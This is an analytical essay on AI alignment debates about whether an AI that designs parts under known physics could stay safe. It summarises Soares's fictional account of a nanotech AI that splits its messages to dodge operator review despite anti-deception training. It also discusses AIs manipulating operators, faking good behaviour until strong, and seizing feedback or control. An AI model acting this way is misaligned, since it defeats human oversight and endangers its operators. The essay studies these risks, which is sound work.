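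He granted that no AI could match a time machine, which could pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery. But apart from the strength of the search, the example also assumes that the time machine can output anything and that its score counts paperclips anywhere in the world. A time machine that could output only a wire diameter, and whose score depended only on the current at which the wire melts, would design perfect fuses.

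### Properties and events

The engineer could score a fuse on its melting current or on whether the house burns down. In the first case, the outcomes are currents, P depends only on copper and heat, and nothing the owner does can change the score. In the second, the outcomes include everything that happens in the house. The thinnest wire might look best because the heater would never run, but an owner who gets cold might replace the fuse with a nail, so a good search needs some model of the owner. If the designer can output text as well as a diameter, a frightening note about the heater might prevent more fires than any wire.

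When the score is based on melting current, a more powerful search therefore finds a wire closer to the ideal, or an error in the simulator, which is a separate problem. The search also finds better ways to influence the owner if the score is based on fires.

Yudkowsky's view of theorem-provers supports this distinction. He told Ngo that the program directing a prover's search could be powerful without being able to reflect on itself, so by his own account power alone does not make a search dangerous. He gave three reasons why science is worse than mathematics: people have to understand and judge the answers, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to think up experiments. Ngo replied that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, and that some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics problems. Designing a part under known physics, with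 a program to score it, is close to the mathematical end of that range.

A commenter under the transcript made much the same argument about an AI that designs nanotechnology. The commenter said that it would need little beyond physics and chemistry and that people could test its designs in simulations and isolated environments, so it would not have to be an agent or especially risky.

The difficulty is that a pivotal act is an event. Placing carbon atoms with fewer than one error in a billion is a property of a molecular tool, whereas melting all the world's GPUs depends on what a great many people do, including those who try to hide their chips. Soares argued that any plan that reliably produces such an event must contain ways of getting back on course. His example was a start-up plan that succeeds nearly every time because it includes superhuman methods for analysing competitors' psychology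 and exploiting their weaknesses. He thought such a plan would be frightening wherever it came from.

A fuse does no goal-directed planning, and neither does a molecular tool in a sealed chamber, but a machine that has to finish its job in the open, against opposition, might. An AI that designs parts to a specification can avoid the riskier work of planning toward a goal only if people can turn the event they want into a list of properties the parts must have.

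### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo also asked why a planning system couldn't be made safe by being non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, just as the visual cortex is non-consequentialist about the objects it recognises. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is by definition a path through time to some outcome.

Ngo then described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. If people give it only hypothetical situations, it has to reason about consequences, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. In his summary two days later, he wrote that a real consequentialist also uses its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its goals, while the hypothetical planner only has the skills.

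Yudkowsky accepted that a planner for hypothetical problems was a coherent thing to build and would be noticeably less dangerous, but he had three reservations. Training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems. A plan that would kill its operators or corrupt their thinking in the imaginary situation might do the same to the real operators. And anyone could describe the actual world to the planner as another hypothetical, which would make it dangerous without any internal change. Soares pointed out that many listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there was one, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous version.

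Developers can now turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model, so that step can be short. But someone still has to take it, and designing a device doesn't always require it. The imaginary situation could be a sealed chamber with the same physics as the real world and no people, where plans that manipulate operators would gain nothing. A machine designed for that chamber could still do terrible damage in air, in water or in someone's lungs, but this would be an accident that engineers can look for in tests, not the result of a search for ways past them.

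### Ninety-nine per cent engineering

Ngo also thought that a plan could have a part that helps whoever carries it out and a part that works against them. He suggested that training might make the harmful part much smaller, for instance by letting through only the broad outline of each plan, though he didn't claim that the AI would see the two parts as different kinds of thing. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only its good part. He said he could write a one-line program that safely outputs an instruction for Ngo to save the world. But to produce an outline that is useful and that people could not have thought of, he argued, an AI would have to understand many complicated things, and the danger lay in that work.

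Ngo agreed that at the limit of ability only the task might matter. But he asked whether a system that can do research beyond humanity's reach, without being unimaginably far ahead, could be trained to spend 99% of its time on the engineering itself and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system which designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought.

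Spending 1% of the thinking on plotting sounds safer than it is. If a design takes as much thought as a hundred engineers could give it, 1% is equivalent to one person plotting full time. That person's chances would depend on what they knew about the operators and how they could reach them, and Yudkowsky assumes in his reply that the 1% is competent.

The share also depends on the score. Training preserves thinking about the operators if it raises the score, as it would when the score includes the operators' approval. If the score is only the measured strength of a material, thinking about the operators wastes time, and training does not favor it. Ngo's proposal would therefore be more promising as a search for tasks where manipulation does not raise the score.

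Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as believing that no training method would lead to the 99% system. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying he meant only the methods people come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world. The claim depends partly on how much time people will have, so someone who expects dangerous AI to spread more slowly has less reason to accept it.

### Who carries out the plan

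Ngo also suggested that the AI could write its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky answered that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* returned to this in November 2021. Shah had summarised Yudkowsky's view as "unexecuted plans are an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky objected that they are no significant improvement if they are meant to be powerful enough for humans to save the world with them. If the plans are weaker than that, he wrote, the AI might as well be a rock.

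Shah was more hopeful. For a written plan to cause extinction, it would have to be so complicated that the people following it didn't notice it led to an outcome they didn't want. An AI would need more intelligence to produce such a plan than to do harm directly, and Shah thought there was a real chance that this difference would be enough for people to carry out a pivotal act first. But Yudkowsky pictured nanotechnology as involving megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that lay trillions of atoms in place, and no human could check what all those instructions were for.

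How well people can protect against a harmful design depends on what they can check. Anyone with a power supply can test a fuse without knowing how the designer chose it. Nobody can read megabytes of atomic instructions, though a laboratory could build one small part and measure it. Such a test works well against honest mistakes, but it is less reliable when the design came from a search for designs that pass the test, particularly if the harmful behaviour begins only outside the laboratory.

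For a while Shah took Yudkowsky to mean that any plan capable of building nanosystems is dangerous, whoever made it. This seemed plainly false if the planner meant well. Shah asked whether a person with greatly enhanced intelligence would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation while leaving the aliens free to correct it. Soares replied that he himself would be capable of helping, but not motivated to. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about himself.

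Shah then settled on a different interpretation, that people gain no safety from reading the plan because a superintelligence with bad aims would choose a plan that convinces them and still serves those aims. On this interpretation, the danger requires a badly motivated planner as well as a powerful plan. Soares accepted that a powerful system that only produced plans for a given goal, and left people able to correct course, would mostly solve the problem. He thought the hard part was getting the system to aim at that.

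### Why the aims would be bad

The premise that a strong search is dangerous therefore assumes something about what the search will aim at. On 13 November Shah asked why, if scientific thinking is dangerous goal-directed search, scientists don't take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky gave several answers that he called dumb: most people aren't clever enough to have the option; Francis Bacon, whom he credited with inventing the concept of science, did want to take over the world with it; and groups with better engineering did conquer large parts of the world.

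Shah replied that people use science in this way because they have a different goal, and gave Yudkowsky himself as an example. Wanting to predict some part of nature is usually a step towards something else, and it doesn't require conquest. Shah also complained that the argument was circular. When he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, the answer was often that an AI with great abilities and a bad goal would kill the people in its way.

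Shah listed arguments that aren't circular, though he did not say that he accepted them. One is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good. Another is that people's feedback will be slightly wrong, and slight errors may be fatal. A third is that an AI with a bad goal could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. A fourth is that humans, the only known intelligence that understands its own situation, don't pursue what evolution selected them for.

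Yudkowsky later returned to the question because he was unhappy to leave it unanswered, and gave two broad kinds of reason. The first, drawn from evolution, was that selection for one result tends to produce minds with other goals that happen to produce that result in the conditions where the selection took place. Humans, selected for reproduction, ended up building Moon rockets without caring much about how many descendants they had. The second was that people can't show an AI what they want, only their judgments of it, which contain systematic errors. An AI that learned perfectly what produces these judgments would learn that fooling the judges, or taking physical control of the feedback, also produces high ratings.

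The argument about human judgment is much weaker when an instrument provides the score, because the model has no human opinions to exploit, though the instrument may be faulty. The argument from evolution still applies, since a model trained to design fuses could in principle contain an inner search for something that only coincided with good fuses during training. To use that search against people, the model would need information about them and outputs that could affect them. A specialised model is much less likely than a general agent to have either.

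Ngo wrote on 12 November that his own debate with Yudkowsky had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of the shift came from arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. He did not find Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence implausible, but doubted that they could support all the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them.

### A project that gets round its operators

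Some researchers hoped to let an AI plan freely while training it not to deceive anyone. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares, posting as So8res, answered them with a fictional story about an AI working on nanotechnology. He called the details unlikely and offered them as one example of a general problem.

The AI's job is to build something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Training has given it internal mechanisms that detect and shut down the beginnings of deceptive thoughts. One day it prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks the plan for flaws, using a method that has worked well before. It notices that longer messages have led to longer delays, and calculates that this one has more than a 1% chance of tying up the laboratory for 200 years.

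The real cause is that the operators read long messages before deciding whether to act on them, and sometimes reject them. The AI has no memory of the rejections, because its developers left those cases out of its training so that it would not learn to resist interruption. It investigates which messages cause delays and finds that novelty matters as well as length. Its reasoning then keeps stopping, because any thought about avoiding the operators' review triggers the mechanisms against deception.

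A part of the AI that monitors its progress treats the stoppage as an ordinary fault. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted connections, a format that has helped it with strategy games and computer networks. The mechanisms against deception have never had to work in this format. The search returns a plan to wait for a particular day of the week, send a dozen or so much smaller requests, and then send the long one. The AI has found a way to avoid careful review without having a thought that it was trained to recognise as deceptive.

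Soares argued that every technique in the story is useful for honest work, so developers can't remove them without crippling the AI. Deception is attractive in the AI's situation because getting past the operators would help it reach its goal, and a general problem-solver is good at finding such facts. One reader objected that the AI had a strong goal of finishing the project but no equally strong goal of being honest, only a set of blocks. If it wanted just as much to be open with its operators, it would apply the same ingenuity to that. The reader added that how to reliably give an AI such a goal is an open question.

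The AI in the story isn't domain-restricted, since its network represents individual operators and how carefully each one checks its work. But an AI that knew nothing of psychology could still learn some of the same behavior. It could learn from a list of times that long messages are linked to delays, and split its messages up. Keeping human modelling out of an inventing AI would therefore not fully protect the operators' review if the AI benefits from faster results.

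Soares saw two possible solutions. Developers could understand the AI's thinking well enough to prevent every harmful combination of techniques, or they could ensure that deceiving the operators wouldn't help the AI. An AI designer that returns one structure, receives a score for its physical properties and then stops comes close to the second, because a delay or refusal doesn't set it back. But if an AI inventor has to run a laboratory, each experiment that its operators postpone or refuse holds up its work.

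## Whether engineering skill spreads to other subjects

An AI that designs molecular parts to a specification might never need a plan that involves people. It could still become dangerous if learning to design those parts also made it good at understanding and manipulating people. Yudkowsky expected this to happen by default, and his reasons come to three steps:

1. A hard invention contains many subproblems that have little in common.
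2. Training tends to find patterns of thought that serve all of these subproblems, because that is easier than finding a separate solution to each.
3. Patterns as general as that also serve for modelling people.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky illustrated the conclusion with a driving program that developers train only on red cars. It learns to stay between the lane markings and to brake before a junction. Neither skill depends on the car's color, so the program will drive a blue car just as well the first time. In a discussion with Ngo on 5 September, Yudkowsky accepted that developers could train the program to refuse to drive blue cars. But they couldn't make it very good with red cars and incapable with blue ones just by leaving blue cars out of the training.

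The comparison illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. A car's colour has no effect on driving, but people differ from molecules in many ways that matter when predicting them. A program that drives cars would need some more training to ride a motorcycle, and much more to haggle over a car's price. Designing molecules and manipulating people could be as similar as driving two cars of different colours, or as different as driving and haggling.

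Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining what such abilities have in common. He argued instead that people who don't know how two abilities work will predictably imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind must both see and hear. Not knowing how two abilities work is therefore a reason to doubt both the impression that they are separate and the impression that they go together.

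Yudkowsky had one piece of evidence, from a 2008 argument with the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky recalled, Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many subjects, with little carrying over from one to another. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, yet people can design cars. GPT-3 later turned out to have a simpler structure and a wider range of abilities than even Yudkowsky had argued for.

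GPT-3 shows that one simple training method can produce many skills. It is weaker evidence that skill in one subject spreads to others, because its training text covered nearly every subject. Testing whether skill spreads would require training a model on engineering alone, then measuring how much faster it learned about people than an untrained model did.

### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky distinguished shallow patterns of thought, which work on problems that resemble the training examples, from deep ones, which work on problems that don't. He suggested testing a system by giving it a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. A model that had only memorised multiplication might answer "27 × 18" but not give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, had shown that even those two skills are closely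 related.

Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as an enormous collection of shallow patterns. On 8 September, Ngo asked why training should produce anything deeper, since many kinds of mind might score well. Yudkowsky answered that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. He said that patterns that overlap and fit together can solve all of them, and that many search methods will find such patterns before they find a separate solution to each subproblem.

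This is more likely to be true when a model has to solve many subproblems. Suppose a trick for solving one subproblem takes up a million parameters, while a general method takes up 20 million, plus 100,000 for each subproblem. With five subproblems, the tricks need 5 million parameters and the general method needs 20.5 million, so training would probably produce the tricks. With a hundred subproblems, the tricks need 100 million and the general method only 30 million. The argument is therefore stronger for an AI that has to carry out a whole invention than for one that designs a single kind of part.

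A general method for engineering might be to split a goal into parts, guess why a part fails, and look for an observation that would distinguish between the possible causes. The same method would help someone get a permit from a reluctant official, but that person would also need facts that engineering doesn't teach, such as what officials fear and who can overrule them. If engineering skill spreads to dealing with people, it does so mostly as an ability to learn about them quickly. An AI with that ability but no information about people could not yet manipulate anyone, though it might need much less information than its builders expected.

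Ngo complained more broadly that Yudkowsky trusted this sort of abstraction too much. In a later conversation in September, the two returned to Yudkowsky's early writing about AI that improves itself. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied there on one powerful idea and paid too little attention to how messy such ideas become when applied to the real world. He suspected that Yudkowsky was making the same mistake in the argument about goal-directed thinking.

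### Handaxes and nuclear power

Human evolution is the main example of skills spreading far beyond what selection rewarded. Humans can build nuclear power stations, though this ability never helped their ancestors reproduce. In Yudkowsky's speculative account, early humans first became somewhat more intelligent, perhaps because those who chipped neat flint handaxes (hand-held stone tools) attracted more mates. At some point it became very valuable to outwit other humans, which required a mental model of them. Humans could then use the same ability to model their own thinking, which made their intelligence much more general. Throughout this process, evolution kept selecting for reproduction on the same savannah.

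He concluded that selection for making handaxes and scheming had produced the genes that let humans build nuclear power stations. He did not think intellectual work was special in this respect. In a comment on Ngo's summary, he wrote that even chipping handaxes is by default deeply connected to taking over the world, provided that somebody learns to chip them in a very general way.

The story supports the claim that skills can spread very far, but it is weak evidence that training an AI only on engineering would produce an understanding of people, which is what someone who fears a domain-restricted AI needs to show. In Yudkowsky's account, selection directly rewarded understanding and outwitting people, and engineering came later as a by-product. An AI that designs molecules has no rivals to outwit during training, so it lacks the pressure that mattered most in the story.

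Ngo proposed comparing how much the score of an AI that does engineering would improve if it started to model humans with how much it would improve if the AI simply got better at engineering. If most of the improvement came from engineering, training should mostly develop engineering skill. Yudkowsky replied that humans had not gained each of their abilities by being rewarded for it, and gave nuclear power as an example.

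Ngo thought that this had happened only because each human generation has to start learning again. A genome is too small to hold what a person learns in a lifetime, so evolution favoured brains that could learn almost anything. A trained model keeps what it has learned in its parameters, so training puts less pressure on it to become a fast, general learner. Yudkowsky had accepted on 5 September that the genome bottleneck helped to make humans general. But developers could create similar pressure without meaning to. If they trained a model on far more kinds of engineering problem than it could memorise, learning how to learn would again be the easier solution.

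*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) questions whether humans are a good example of generality. It points out that people call human intelligence general either because an average adult can do many kinds of task or because a person can specialise in nearly any of them, from medicine to plumbing. It argues that both descriptions are circular, because they define generality by what humans can do. This is a fair objection to the claim that humans can learn everything, but Yudkowsky's argument needs only the weaker claim that humans learned many things evolution never rewarded, which is plainly true.

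### Beavers

A beaver builds dams well but can't learn to build a bridge or a furnace. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could similarly build molecular machines with a set of specialised abilities and no general ability to learn. Such an AI would have some built-in safety because it would not apply its skill to anything else.

He doubted it because animals have so few technologies. Iron claws would be useful to a predator, but no species has evolved to collect ore, make charcoal and smelt iron in a clay furnace. Only humans, the one animal with a general ability to learn, do such things. But he cautioned against relying on this argument, since no animal plays chess either, and narrow programs play it better than any human. They can do so partly because computer chips are faster and more exact than neurons.

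Ngo added that some things, such as a spinning wheel, are easy for engineers but very hard for evolution. Evolution can only reach a new ability through steps that each help the animal, or at least don't kill it. A predator that collected iron ore would gain nothing from it without a furnace, which human engineers can supply. Ngo suggested that an animal with a little human help might evolve very differently from one without it, and that people might likewise fill the gaps in an AI that is far from general.

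Soon after this, Yudkowsky said of an AI good only at designing nanosystems, "Perhaps, but not by default." He said that the task contained a number of subproblems, and that restricting an AI to it was not the easiest way to get one that could build nanotechnology. In his view, developers would have to work specifically on keeping the skill from spreading to other subjects, like making a driver of red cars unable to drive blue ones. He was not sure he could explain how he knew this.

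### What brains were selected for

Ngo drew the opposite lesson from evolution. He argued that human brains were shaped by a hard physical environment and by competition for status within groups, and hardly at all by science, so they are unusually good at seeking power and poor at research for their size. An AI trained on science has the opposite history, so Ngo expected it to match Einstein as a scientist well before it matched a comparably gifted human at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but said that anyone who didn't know what the two tasks had in common would overestimate how far an AI could advance in science before it also became good at taking over the world.

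In the document he wrote on 25 September, Ngo tried to explain the largest known jump in ability, the one between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky could cite as evidence that a mind crosses a sharp threshold when it becomes general. Ngo thought the two species' brains were too similar, and the species had diverged too recently, for humans to have acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He pointed instead to humans' bigger brains, their many small adaptations for learning from each other (such as infants' attention to speech and habit of imitation), and the rich culture they grow up in.

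In this view, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution never directed it towards technology. Culture could accumulate only once individuals copied each other accurately enough, and progress then suddenly became fast. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo expected them to get no comparable jump from it later. Commenters on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* have a similar dispute. One side argues that humans became able to understand nature without any sharp change in their minds, and the other argues that the structure of the mind itself changed.

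Ngo then imagined a species with no more general intelligence than a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning and technology as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed it would be superhuman at research and could make progress in new areas of science, much as a chimpanzee can find its way through an unfamiliar forest. He conceded this was a strange thought experiment. On 4 October Yudkowsky said he found such a species hard to picture.

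The document also considers an AI that was trained only to answer questions and does so as well as a human. Ngo thought that getting it to act effectively in the world would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching an adult a new abstract subject. Beth Barnes, who commented on the draft, was not convinced and found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than chimpanzee social life and science do. Her objection is strong for an AI that answers questions about everything, including what people will do, but weaker for one that only answers questions about molecules.

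Carl Shulman argued that abilities could also rise together without any new kind of thinking, because an AI that makes fewer mistakes at each step can carry out much longer chains of reasoning. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing n steps that each succeed with probability p is pⁿ. A chain of 100 steps therefore succeeds about 37% of the time when p = 0.99 and about 90% of the time when p = 0.999. Shulman listed programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion as areas where greater accuracy could have this effect. An AI made more reliable for engineering might therefore also become much better at other kinds of long plans, if its general reasoning has improved and not just its knowledge of chemistry.

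### How far shallow thinking can go

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 4 October, Ngo made another argument, about where the limit of narrow AI would fall. He asked about a person at the tenth percentile of human intelligence, who both men agreed has general intelligence. Ngo expected AI to outdo this person at research before anybody built AGI. If that happened, he argued, Yudkowsky would have to believe that the limit of narrow AI fell in the small gap between this person and Einstein, which would be a strange coincidence.

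Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence by placing the limit lower. He thought shallow systems would not reach even the tenth percentile at real science, however well they wrote about it. He could believe that a later GPT might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, if all its points were already on the internet. He compared this to a person with an excellent memory and some talent for paraphrase, who could debate equally well but could not discover anything, invent the first handaxe or design nanotechnology.

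He also doubted that GPT-4, or even GPT-5 if it were just a larger GPT-3, would write correct and reasonable science papers. General language models now produce new scientific results. But they learned from nearly everything people have written, and developers have added other kinds of training, so their success doesn't show that a narrow system could do the same. Yudkowsky had said that if shallow systems began to do science, he would suspect that their shallow patterns had added up to something deep.

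That answer makes his view hard to test, because success at science would count as evidence of depth. He did say he would be surprised by a system that was a skilled scientist because it had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he could not absolutely rule it out. He recalled that in 2014 many people would have expected machines to master driving before Go, and would have been wrong about which one needed deeper thought.

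### The steps in inventing nanotechnology

On 4 October Ngo asked Yudkowsky which steps of thought he believed the invention of nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky was reluctant to say much, because he did not want to help anyone build AGI, but he gave this list:

- thinking outside the usual approaches;
- throwing away generalisations that governed earlier answers, and even earlier questions;
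- inventing new ways to represent the questions;
- working out which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them.

The inventor would have to do this in unfamiliar subjects, where simulating a billion training examples would be impractical. Yudkowsky then asked why anything this powerful would fail to notice itself or the existence of humans.

Suppose a team is building a molecular arm that places atoms one at a time, but the arm keeps putting them in the wrong place. The team has been asking which material would make the arm stiffer. Then someone realises that heat will always shake the arm, and asks instead how many misplaced atoms the finished machine can tolerate. The team could not have found this question in a table of known materials. To answer it, they need a way to describe machines by the errors they can tolerate, and they have to run different experiments.

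This helps explain why Yudkowsky expected the restriction to fail. An AI that only optimises stiffness stays within the problem its builders gave it, but one whose job includes replacing bad questions with better ones has no clear place to stop. If parts arrive late, it could consider whether a different design would need fewer of them, or why the people who deliver them are slow. It can only make progress on the second question, though, if it has some information about those people.

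Ngo compared the problem to building cars, which have thousands of parts that each do something specific. He suggested that early engines did not depend much on deep principles. Yudkowsky disagreed, and said that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. This was an overstatement, because Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of heat engines until 1824. But people could see a Newcomen engine leak and repair it with a hammer. Someone who builds with single atoms can tinker much less and has to depend more on theory.

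Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that a model like AlphaFold would do only a small part of the work. Yudkowsky said that it lacked the necessary concepts and any machinery to invent or use them. Ngo found this "fairly persuasive" but still expected people to find cleverer and cleverer uses for narrow systems. For instance, if there were too few simulations to train one system, they could train another to help produce more. Yudkowsky answered that this would not work when real tests were expensive and simulations impossibly expensive, because the second system would also have too few examples to learn from.

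Thinking about nanotechnology made Ngo more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence, when it came, would bring a sudden change. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow AI. A little later he added that going through the steps had made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling, but he was not sure how much of this came from a general feeling that intelligence is magic.

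### Whether new concepts need a goal

Of the items on Yudkowsky's list, inventing new concepts seems hardest for a narrow model. Ngo described two views of how scientists do it. In the first, scientists work deliberately toward a goal, choosing a hypothesis, testing it and deciding what to try next. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern recognition that has little to do with how the insight will be used. If the second view were right, a system could supply insights without being much of an agent.

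Yudkowsky said that the first was true and the second false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in particular places, and that if they chose those places by intuition, past successes and failures had trained that intuition. He compared this to how an adult walks without planning each step, having once learned by falling over.

Ngo accepted that the first view probably fits human scientists better, but thought this might be because evolution never trained humans for science. In sport, which uses abilities that evolution did train, a coach decides what to practise, but the player's performance depends almost entirely on intuition. A narrow AI might be like the player, with human scientists as its coach. The scientists would choose the questions, and the AI would supply intuitions about molecules that no human has.

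This is a reasonable hope for problems that people already know how to state. It is less promising when progress depends on a question nobody has thought of, because the coach has to think of it. Yudkowsky's argument about trained intuition allows for such an arrangement, since an AI that is trained to predict molecules could develop intuitions about molecules without developing any about people. But the argument also implies that an AI is unlikely to have an insight unless something has rewarded it for looking in the right places.

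### Protein folding and a self-assembling computer

On 8 September Ngo asked what distinguishes protein folding, which AlphaFold 2 had largely solved, from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky thought their disagreement might depend on the answer. He believed the second task required a different kind of thinking. If it didn't, he said, people could perhaps do it with a future AlphaFold 3, which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He thought anyone with a specific idea of why no AI can design such nanotechnology yet would see that the task needs abilities a protein predictor lacks.

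One difference is that biologists had already measured the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, whereas nobody has a self-assembling molecular computer for an AI to learn from. Natural proteins are also an easier place to start, because evolution has already discarded most of those that don't fold properly.

Another difference is between predicting an outcome and bringing it about. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats these as two kinds of work that intelligence does. It explains that developers train models to predict by scoring them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, while one that gave it 0.1 scores about −2.3. Every known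 answer therefore provides a measure of how good the prediction was, which gradient descent can use.

A designer of a self-assembling computer gets much less help of this sort. Suppose the computer needs 1,000 kinds of part and each part's design has a 99% chance of working. The chance that all of them work is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Nearly every attempt fails, and the designer can't tell from the failure alone which parts were faulty. The designer has to find them or invent a layout that works despite faults.

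The computer also poses more kinds of problems. Its parts have to come together in the right order, carry signals, get energy, lose heat and avoid sticking to everything else. Solving one of these problems may make another worse. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, this variety would lead training to find general patterns.

But most of these differences apply to the project as a whole, and people can divide a project into parts. Engineers already know how to lay out the logic of a computer. They could ask one model for a molecule that switches a current and another for two surfaces that stick only to each other, and each request would be much closer to protein folding. They can't easily divide up the decision about which parts to ask for, particularly if it depends on a concept that nobody has yet.

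Yudkowsky's own record is a reason to be cautious when judging which problems are deep. He told Ngo that in 2008 some people doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He said he had been confident that it could, but he did not foresee that a system with so little general intelligence would do it by 2021.

### A small amount of causal reasoning

An AI limited to engineering has to understand some causes and effects, but Ngo thought this understanding could be limited. The AI might know how to cause changes in a test tube, in the shallow way that GPT-3 understood language, and have no idea how to run a company. How much it understood would depend on its training data.

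Yudkowsky thought that the amount of causal reasoning an AI does matters less than the machinery it needs to do any. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one dose of an mRNA vaccine would be hardly easier than asking for a hundred million, because nearly all the difficulty is in making the first. The comparison holds if all reasoning about causes depends on one general mechanism, as every dose depends on the same factory, but not if an AI can learn cause and effect separately for each subject, as many animals seem to. Yudkowsky said the separate kind of reasoning would cover one preprogrammed subject, would not be learned in a general way, and would take place in a part of the system that its builders could separate from the rest.

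Ngo also expected AI to lack abilities that its training did not reward. An agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might understand its data very well but forget what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky considered such limits one of the obvious precautions, but said that AI can exceed the limits it was trained with. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL could use about 4,000 tokens after training on stretches of about 380. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky said that even a hundredfold increase would not surprise him.

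If an AI lacks some ability, people can supply it. Ngo used this to argue that AI's effects would grow gradually, since at every stage humans would do whatever the machines could not. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and expected profitable industries in which humans did most of the work and an AI did one thing well. But he thought a pivotal act would require many different abilities at once, and he did not expect such combinations to do wholly new things of that kind.

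People and a narrow AI also have to understand each other, which may require the AI to know something about people. In the comments on *An example of deadly nongeneral AI*, one reader argued that a medical AI with no model of human minds would lay out its whole plan when asked, because it would know nothing about lying. Another asked how such an AI could understand a request for a full explanation. The problem is smaller if engineers send the AI a formal specification and get back a structure, but then they get no explanation of why the structure should work.

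### Impossible, unlikely or too late

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky repeatedly denied that a domain-restricted inventor would be impossible to build. When asked, in effect, whether a driver of red cars could be totally unable to drive blue ones, he answered "In principle, sure!" He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build almost any mind they wanted, even a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His argument is therefore no reason to stop looking for a way to build one.

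He did claim that such an inventor is unlikely by default. He expected that if developers used something like present methods to train an AI until it could invent nanotechnology, the first one to succeed would be general. His expectation is plausible if a single system has to do the whole invention, since the subproblems are so varied and some of them require new questions. It is much less convincing for a system that designs one kind of part, is scored on how its designs perform physically, and gets its questions from people. The evidence from evolution does not settle the matter, because the only general minds we know of came from selection that rewarded understanding other minds.

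A restricted inventor might also arrive too late. Yudkowsky told Ngo that much of his concern was about what happens first. Even if somebody knew how to build a restricted inventor, a less careful group might build a dangerous general AI sooner because it would not spend time on the restriction. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that AI systems would at some point start to work very well in areas far outside their training, including areas that let them reshape the world in the way humans do but chimpanzees don't. He called this a "sharp left turn" and said he was stating the view rather than arguing for it. If he is right, narrow systems can only help before that point.

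One reply is that progress has been smooth so far, so developers will learn from each generation of models and correct the problems they find. In the comments on *Sharp left turn discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restated this reply, uncharitably by his own account, as the claim that no sharp turn will ever come because none has come yet. That inference is weak if general ability has a threshold, but better if Ngo was right that the jump between chimpanzees and humans came from culture, which AI systems have had from the beginning.

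Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about general AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), it argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default. A review in Lawfare replied that this case depends on three questions the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. An AI restricted to one domain would have to do its inventing in that period.

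General systems have a large lead. Companies can sell one model to lawyers, programmers and doctors, and the income pays for the next model. A model that designs only molecular parts has far fewer customers. But it only has to help people build one decisive technology before a general AI becomes able to take control. The time available depends partly on whether governments and companies slow the development of general systems.

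## Design under known physics as a search problem

A domain-restricted AI has its best chance where scientists already know the relevant laws. A designer can then test ideas by calculation, and neither the calculation nor the scoring of designs has to involve people. Drexler based his case for molecular machines on this kind of design long before computers could do much of it. Specialised models now do parts of it routinely.

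### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. LessWrong's short reference entry *exploratory engineering* compares it to the first phase of ordinary engineering, in which designers sketch a product and estimate how well it would work. Ordinary engineers then manufacture the product, while exploratory engineers use the design to learn what a future factory could produce, even if no present factory can.

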